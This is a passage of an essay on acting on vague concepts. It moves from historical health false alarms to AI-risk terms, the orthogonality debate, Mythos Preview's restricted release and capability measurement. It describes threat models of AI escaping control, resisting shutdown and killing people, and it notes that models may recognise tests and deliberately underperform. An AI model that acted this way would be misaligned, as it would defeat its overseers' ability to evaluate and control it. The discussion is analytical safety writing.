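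### Knowledge from falsehood

Someone who believed that foul air caused disease, and inferred that the main sewers would protect London, reached a true conclusion from a false premise. Philosophers traditionally denied that such a person knew the conclusion, because reaching a truth from a false belief seems to be a matter of luck.

In his 2005 paper "Knowledge from Falsehood", the philosopher Ted Warfield challenged the view that knowledge can't be inferred from a false premise. In his example, a speaker counts 53 people at his talk and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice, and there are actually 52. His premise is false, but it would be odd to say he doesn't know he has enough handouts.

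In "Useful False Beliefs" (2008), Peter Klein proposed that, roughly, a false belief can give someone knowledge if it implies a truth that supports the same conclusion, and if the person's evidence also supports that truth. The speaker's count implies that there are fewer than 100 people in the room, and his count is good evidence of that. Other philosophers think the speaker has knowledge despite the falsehood, because his conclusion rests on the true belief that there are about fifty people, which he also holds or could easily form. Both sides usually agree that he knows his conclusion is true.

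Quarantine can fit Klein's condition fairly well. Suppose a Habsburg official thought that plague often took forty days to appear, and inferred that a traveller who had been well for forty days was not about to develop it. His premise was false, since symptoms appeared within 21 days. But it implied that they appeared within forty days, and the border stations had plenty of evidence for that. He plausibly knew that the traveller was safe to admit, at least if his luggage carried no infected fleas.

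The sewers are a worse example. Officials who believed that foul air caused cholera had already flushed the drains, mistakenly but just as confidently. Someone who used the same belief ten years later to support Bazalgette's plan was right more by luck than by knowledge, unless they also had the weaker reason that sewage should be kept away from people altogether.

Policymakers don't need knowledge in this sense. By the earlier rule for precautions, a 3% chance of an epidemic can justify acting, even though someone who thinks the chance is 3% doesn't know that an epidemic is coming. Policymakers can learn from the margin for error that Warfield's speaker left. He could have missed 47 people and still had enough handouts, just as a forty-day quarantine was nearly twice as long as plague needed. But a margin protects people only from being wrong about an amount. If Chadwick's commission had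 flushed the drains twice as thoroughly, it would have made the river worse.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Seven cases can't show how often vague concepts lead to good precautions, because people tend to remember the precautions that turned out to matter. Historians write about London's sewers because they helped, and about the treatment of the thymus because it caused cancer. If a town fenced off a harmless pond for fear of its vapours and later took the fence down, there is probably no record of it.

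There are also too few cases to test six explanations properly. Suppose all six were worthless, and each sorted the seven cases into successes and failures by the toss of a coin. The chance that a particular one would get at least six cases right is 8/128, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is

1 − (120/128)⁶ ≈ 32%

so an explanation that fits nearly every case might do so by accident.

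A better test would start with a list of alarms drawn up without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur did something like this with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridation to birth control pills. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. He considered who raised the alarm, what biases its supporters had and how the media covered it. The source of a warning is not a simple guide, however. Rachel Carson correctly warned the public that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, points out that she had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist and citizen.

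### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for examples. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of which came from a handful of authors.

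In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. For this evidence, they consulted international bodies such as the WHO first, then national agencies, then scientific journals. They sorted the cases into six groups.

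| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| The danger was real (about a third of cases) | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled (about a third) | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several dangers | Nuclear power |
| The precaution carried risks of its own | Restricting nitrites in cured meat |
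| Genuine false alarm (four cases) | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. Like the navy, the regulators applied a lesson outside the conditions that had produced it, though they could not have known this when they required the label.

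The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts had several reasons to expect another pandemic. One was a theory that major epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another was a theory that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Both theories suggested an epidemic was due soon, but they were based on very few past epidemics. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated.

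Ford's decision was still fairly reasonable. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 to 7%. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Other officials thought distributing it would then take too long, and they may have been right, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The case for waiting became stronger when the same virus gave six British volunteers at most minor symptoms.

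Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored, but their figures don't establish this. They started from accusations, so 4 out of 88 measures how often the accusers were right by a strict standard, not how often precautions are unnecessary. The standard also leaves out anything that regulators did not order. It would exclude some British parents' refusal of the MMR vaccine over a danger that didn't exist, though most people would call that a false alarm. It would also exclude the thymus X-rays, because doctors chose to give them.

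### Wildavsky's case against the alarms

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the writers who supplied many of the 88 cases. In *But is it true?* (1995), he reviewed the evidence on some of the best-known American scares, including pesticide residues on cranberries, the chemical waste at Love Canal, asbestos, DDT and acid rain. According to a review in the *New York Times*, he found claims of imminent catastrophe "mostly false, unproven, or negligible", except for the damage to the ozone layer. He ended the book by rejecting the precautionary principle.

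Wildavsky and Hansen's group differ partly in how they counted unsettled cases. Wildavsky counted a lack of proof against the alarm, while Hansen and his colleagues counted it against the claim that the alarm was false. About a third of the 88 cases were unsettled, so this choice alone changes the totals substantially. Neither method shows how many of the unsettled dangers were real.

They also disagree about small dangers. Wildavsky claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to America's forests, crops, lakes or people. A 1996 US government assessment found that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed the danger as real. Wildavsky was wrong if he meant there was no damage, but closer to the truth if he meant most forests were unharmed.

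His scepticism about global warming has held up less well, because the earth has since warmed roughly in line with the better projections. That error doesn't show that the other alarms he criticised were justified, and he was right to ask for evidence about each one separately. Even where a danger was real, he could still argue that the remedy cost too much. Even if acid rain was a real danger, whether it was worth cutting sulphur emissions to protect the mountain forests depends on how much damage the cuts would prevent, there and elsewhere, and on what they would cost.

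## Reasoning about AI with vague concepts of capability

Mazur could judge the health warnings of the 1950s with decades of hindsight, but people who worry about AI have to decide what to do now. Many of them rely on the terms "general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. Both are capability concepts, which describe what an AI system can do.

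### Defining intelligence by what it does

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think the concept of intelligence is good enough to act on. In an online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but they all turn other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). A chess program, for example, is good at steering only within a chess game.

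Prediction has a fairly objective measure. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If its score is the probability it gave to the right answer, it does best by exaggerating. Claiming 100% earns 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If its score is the logarithm of that probability, honesty pays. The honest forecast then averages

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

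while claiming 90% averages −0.54, and claiming 100% brings an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong.

As an AI gets better at prediction, its forecasts move closer to the truth. Steering has no similar standard of correctness, because two equally skilled generals may want opposite outcomes, so an AI can get better at steering without its goals moving any closer to what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what makes superintelligence so dangerous.

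*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers yes, because people have learned to fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, though their ancestors never needed to do either. It admits that it cannot define generality precisely and that nobody has a mature theory of how generality works. It suggests asking how much a system can learn, not how much it knows. A newcomer who studies a map of the town can find her way to places that someone who has memorised three routes cannot.

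This definition improves on miasma because it includes no claim about mechanism that could turn out to be false. It gives people a reason to be careful with anything that steers well towards a goal they don't know, whatever is inside it. It is less helpful for deciding when to act. Engineers can state an engine's power in watts before connecting it to anything, but general intelligence has no such unit, so people may learn how capable a system is only by watching what it does.

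### Müller and Cannon's argument

Vagueness can also hide a gap in an argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
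- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has.

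Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that there are better things to do. A machine that surpassed people at everything should be able to reconsider its goals in this way too.

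If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

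The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but points out that it would need a standard for comparing them. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

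A machine that values paperclips might switch to a new goal under threat. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine switches, and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine then switches for the sake of paperclips.

He also answers the question about Go. A very intelligent machine can consider any thought that people can, but it will reject those it finds false, just as it would reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", the machine is right to reject the claim that killing everyone is bad when the killing doesn't affect the game.

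The reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Häggström concedes that his reasoning partly assumes these three claims are not all true, and he doubts that they are. Even if they were, people might not be safe, because the true morality could favour turning all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale within a century at around 10%.

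Häggström has the stronger argument in the main dispute. A machine must understand people to plan a bribe, but it doesn't have to share their values. The risk argument also needs much less than the second premise states, because only some harmful goals, not all goals, have to be compatible with superintelligence. To block the argument, Müller and Cannon would have to show that great intelligence rules out nearly all harmful goals, and the history of clever people gives little support for that.

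They were still right that the word "superintelligence" leaves open whether a system would reconsider its goals. They also accept that a merely instrumental AI could do great damage, and that the risk of extinction is worth investigating. Testing a powerful system before connecting it to anything important therefore makes sense on either view, whereas Chadwick's flushing made sense on only one view of how disease spread.

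### Two more objections to the vocabulary

"Goal-directed" has a similar problem. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that companies want AI that can pursue an objective without instructions for every step. Utility maximisation, the kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals dangerous, is much stronger. It means always choosing whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes, which gives a system reason to acquire every resource that could raise its score.

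Many useful systems might fall well short of maximising. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y". It would tidy the house without looking for strange new ways to do so. Customers might prefer such a robot, since a true maximiser would be hard to use safely. The argument for danger therefore needs evidence about how close real systems come to maximising, and how close they can come before they are dangerous.

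Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, objects more broadly in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, calculate its limits or test for its presence. He thinks people who want extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research, should have to support them with something as rigorous as computational complexity theory. That theory classifies problems by how much computation they require, however clever the solver. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest route through a long list of cities, and most experts think there isn't one. Adams suggests using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

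He is right that extreme measures need better support than mild ones, because under the earlier rule for precautions, the more burdensome a measure is, the more probable the danger must be to justify it. But his standard would have ruled out quarantine against plague.

Hard problems also protect less than he suggests, because most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in software and don't require solving them. The protection is also less certain than it looks, since nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and expert reviewers had found nothing comparable in the previous two years.

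### Whether general intelligence already exists

In early 2026, the researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. People judge each other's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, and the researchers argue that current language models qualify by that standard.

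Philosophers objected in the comments. Tim Maudlin replied that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers matters too. Daniel Story pointed out that the four first define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans.

Other researchers think the term "AGI" has no coherent meaning. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that not even humans are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is poor at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. The researchers suggest that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. They reject seven definitions of AGI as unachievable, inconsistent or impossible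 to assess, and propose judging systems by how quickly they learn new tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that general intelligence comes in degrees but deny that it fits on one scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a user asking it whether Anthropic's own software accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory answers, and found out which was right only when the user told it to run a test.

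One proposal is to drop "intelligence" and measure generality directly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance across a range of tasks:

G = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ

Each f is the model's performance on one kind of task, from 0 to 1, and each q is that task's share of the range. Which model scores higher overall can depend on the shares. Suppose one model scores 0.9 at programming and 0.3 at giving medical advice, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. If programming makes up 80% of the tasks, the first model scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.62. If the tasks are split evenly, the second does, 0.65 to 0.60.

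No experiment can settle what the shares should be. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI depends on a judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI, for instance, defines it by economically valuable work, while Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

This dispute matters a lot if a law or company policy requires some action "when AGI arrives". By Chen and colleagues' standard, that action is already overdue, while Goldfeder and colleagues would deny that the phrase describes anything. The dispute matters less for the risk itself, because a system could be dangerously good at one task and hopeless at others. Failure at an easy task is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

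### Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their systems.

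Anthropic took its first precaution because of a vague concept, general capability. Early in training, it saw signs that a model had very strong general capabilities, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Later tests showed a leap in hacking ability. Anthropic attributes that ability to the model's skill at coding and reasoning, so the rough idea of general capability had been a useful guide. If the concern had proved groundless, the check would have delayed wider use by only a day.

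The restriction was a bigger step, and Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it. The policy covered dangers such as biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and the company concluded that catastrophic risk from these remained low. Anthropic restricted the model because it judged that there was a danger the policy's thresholds did not cover.

Within weeks, people were questioning the alarm. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) found that many cybersecurity specialists had reacted more calmly than governments.

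Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the result does not show whether a model with this capability would choose to use it.

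### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The research group Epoch AI clarified the dispute by dividing "hacking ability" into two skills. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill separately.

| | Exploiting flaws | Finding flaws |
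|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 15 benchmarks combined into one index | Counts of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations |
| Result | About 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13) | 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May |
| Main difficulty | Top models had nearly the maximum score on several older tests | Spending on the search rose at the same time |
| Epoch AI's verdict | A large improvement | A very capable model, but the size of the advance is unclear |

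The impressive counts of flaws could be due to the better model or to the far larger budgets for searching, because organisations got both at once. Low-lying districts of London presented the same problem, because they had both bad air and bad water. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget. The nearest thing to one came from curl, heavily checked software whose developers had reportedly already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

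Dividing the concept also explained why informed people disagreed. Some who thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests that both models had nearly mastered. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was clearly ahead on newer and harder tests of exploitation.

It also affects how much good the restriction could do. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a general release would have raised this by 5% for seven months, a loss of about $14.6 billion. If the restriction prevented half of that, the expected saving would be

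0.1 × 0.5 × $14.6 billion ≈ $730 million

which is several times the $104 million that Anthropic committed in credits and donations, though the company also gave up sales. But if the main danger lay in finding flaws, and attackers could already do that with other models, the restriction might prevent only 5% of the loss. It would then save about $73 million. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate that the case for restriction depended mostly on the exploits.

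The restriction could not work for long, because other developers would match Mythos Preview in about seven months if they kept to the trend. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that models anyone can download were already making the debate irrelevant. Anthropic had expected the ability to spread and was trying to give defenders a head start. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the absence of a disaster since April does not show that the restriction was unnecessary.

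Anthropic's monitoring places exploit development in a "high risk dual use" category and flaw detection in a milder one, because most people who look for flaws want to fix them. The company planned to block most requests for exploit development in later models on general release. By October it had set up three levels of access for security professionals. A company that thought only of "hacking ability" would have had to permit both skills or block both, and blocking both would have kept defenders from repairing their own software.

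OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because of a much vaguer concern. thezvi recalls in *Claude Mythos* that the company did not know what would happen if anyone could produce text on demand. The model turned out to be harmless, but thezvi thinks the concern was reasonable at the time. OpenAI could do little except wait, because it had not identified anything to fix.

### Measuring capability in hours

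Some researchers hope to replace vague terms with measurements. The best known is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. They stood at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

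Unlike "general intelligence", time horizons allow forecasts that people can check. The AI Security Institute uses a similar measure for hacking. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this measure doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. The first figure implies growth of 2.8 times in a year and the second 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Because the institute had a measure to check its estimates against, it discovered within months that both were wrong.

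A success rate of 50% is a natural place to compare models but not always the right one for judging danger. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack only 30% of the time. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A hospital that wanted to rely on the same model would need it to succeed nearly every time.

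Measures of capability also depend on tasks whose answers somebody can check. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also tracks an index built from hundreds of benchmarks. The index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on when the company counted the recent period as starting. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the new model.

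Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not think it could replace senior researchers. The company admitted that outsiders would find this judgement hard to check. Its exact measures could no longer settle the question when they would have been most useful, so it had to rely on something closer to the vague concept.

### Defining superintelligence in law

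A law needs a definition that a court can apply before the danger arrives. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI.

If a superintelligence would escape human control, as the first premise of the risk argument states, a ban that applies only once one exists comes too late. Legislators therefore need an earlier sign, which the precursor list is meant to provide. In November 2026, the magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover systems people already use.

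That objection is serious but not decisive. Quarantine officers also detained far more goods than carried plague, because they couldn't tell which bales were dangerous. A broad definition is a sensible margin for error if the traits lead to superintelligence and the burden of stopping is bearable. But outlawing existing AI products would be a heavy burden, whereas soaking a trader's coins in vinegar was a very light one. Supporters would need to show that current systems are close enough to the danger to justify that burden, and they can't do that with a list of traits alone.

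In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This concept is closer to a particular mechanism, but it is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's engineers already use Claude to help develop its successors, so a court would have to decide how much help counts. That would probably not be easy, since the company has had difficulty judging its own threshold.

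### Applying the six tests

The six tests drawn from the historical cases favour the narrower concepts, though not on every point.

| Test | Superintelligence | Skill at exploiting flaws | Time horizon | Precursor traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sign share a cause with the danger? | Unclear, since people disagree about the signs | Yes, the same skill works in tests and attacks | Partly, since long harmful projects also need persistence | Depends on the trait |
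| Does the precaution stop the danger or only the sign? | The concept suggests no particular precaution | It delays the danger until other models catch up | A limit might only teach developers to score lower | It stops the danger if superintelligence requires the traits |
| Is there feedback on the outcome? | Not before one exists | Yes, from real attacks | Quick on scores, but not on harm | Little, if the ban works |
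| Is there independent evidence? | Little | Yes, from several testers | Some, from METR and the AI Security Institute | Depends on the trait |
| Are mistakes cheap? | Yes for research, no for a ban | Fairly, since a company can lift a restriction | Yes | No |
| Do the original conditions still hold? | No | Mostly, but real targets have defenders | Only for tasks that people can check | Uncertain |

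"General intelligence" does worst on the last test, and "superintelligence" has the same problem. People formed the idea of general intelligence by observing other people, in whom many mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who can find a flaw in an operating system can usually be trusted to check a simple fact. The idea may be less reliable for machines with a different pattern of abilities, a little as limes were less reliable than lemons for preventing scurvy.

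The concept of skill at exploiting flaws works best because testers can measure the harmful ability directly. But it is narrow, so a company that tracked only exploits would learn nothing about other dangers, such as biological weapons. Rough concepts of general capability are still useful for deciding when to look for new dangers, as long as looking takes few resources.

### Where the comparison with disease and climate breaks down

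Farr and Snow began to study cholera after it had killed thousands of Londoners, and they could count the dead in each district, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. If the worst predictions are right, nobody could learn from the first failure, whereas survivors of the 1907 tsunami on Simeulue could pass on what had happened.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem doctors did not face when they studied cholera or weighed a thymus. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Mythos Preview and checked whether the model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

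Climate is a closer comparison in one respect, because people produce both carbon dioxide and AI and could choose to produce less. But Charney's group could calculate warming to within a factor of about three from the measured amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody can similarly calculate the harm an AI model will do from its size or its score on a test. The danger from AI also changes much faster than the danger from plague did. Plague in 1720 was much the same disease as in 1377, so officials could refine one set of rules for centuries. With AI, a seven-month lead in hacking ability may be gone before a legislature has finished debating it.

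The remedy is different too. Venice had no reason to give anyone infected wool, but defenders used Mythos Preview to find and repair the same kinds of flaws that attackers would have used it to exploit. Giving the model to more people therefore increases both the danger and the protection, and the balance depends on whether defenders can repair their software before attackers reach it.
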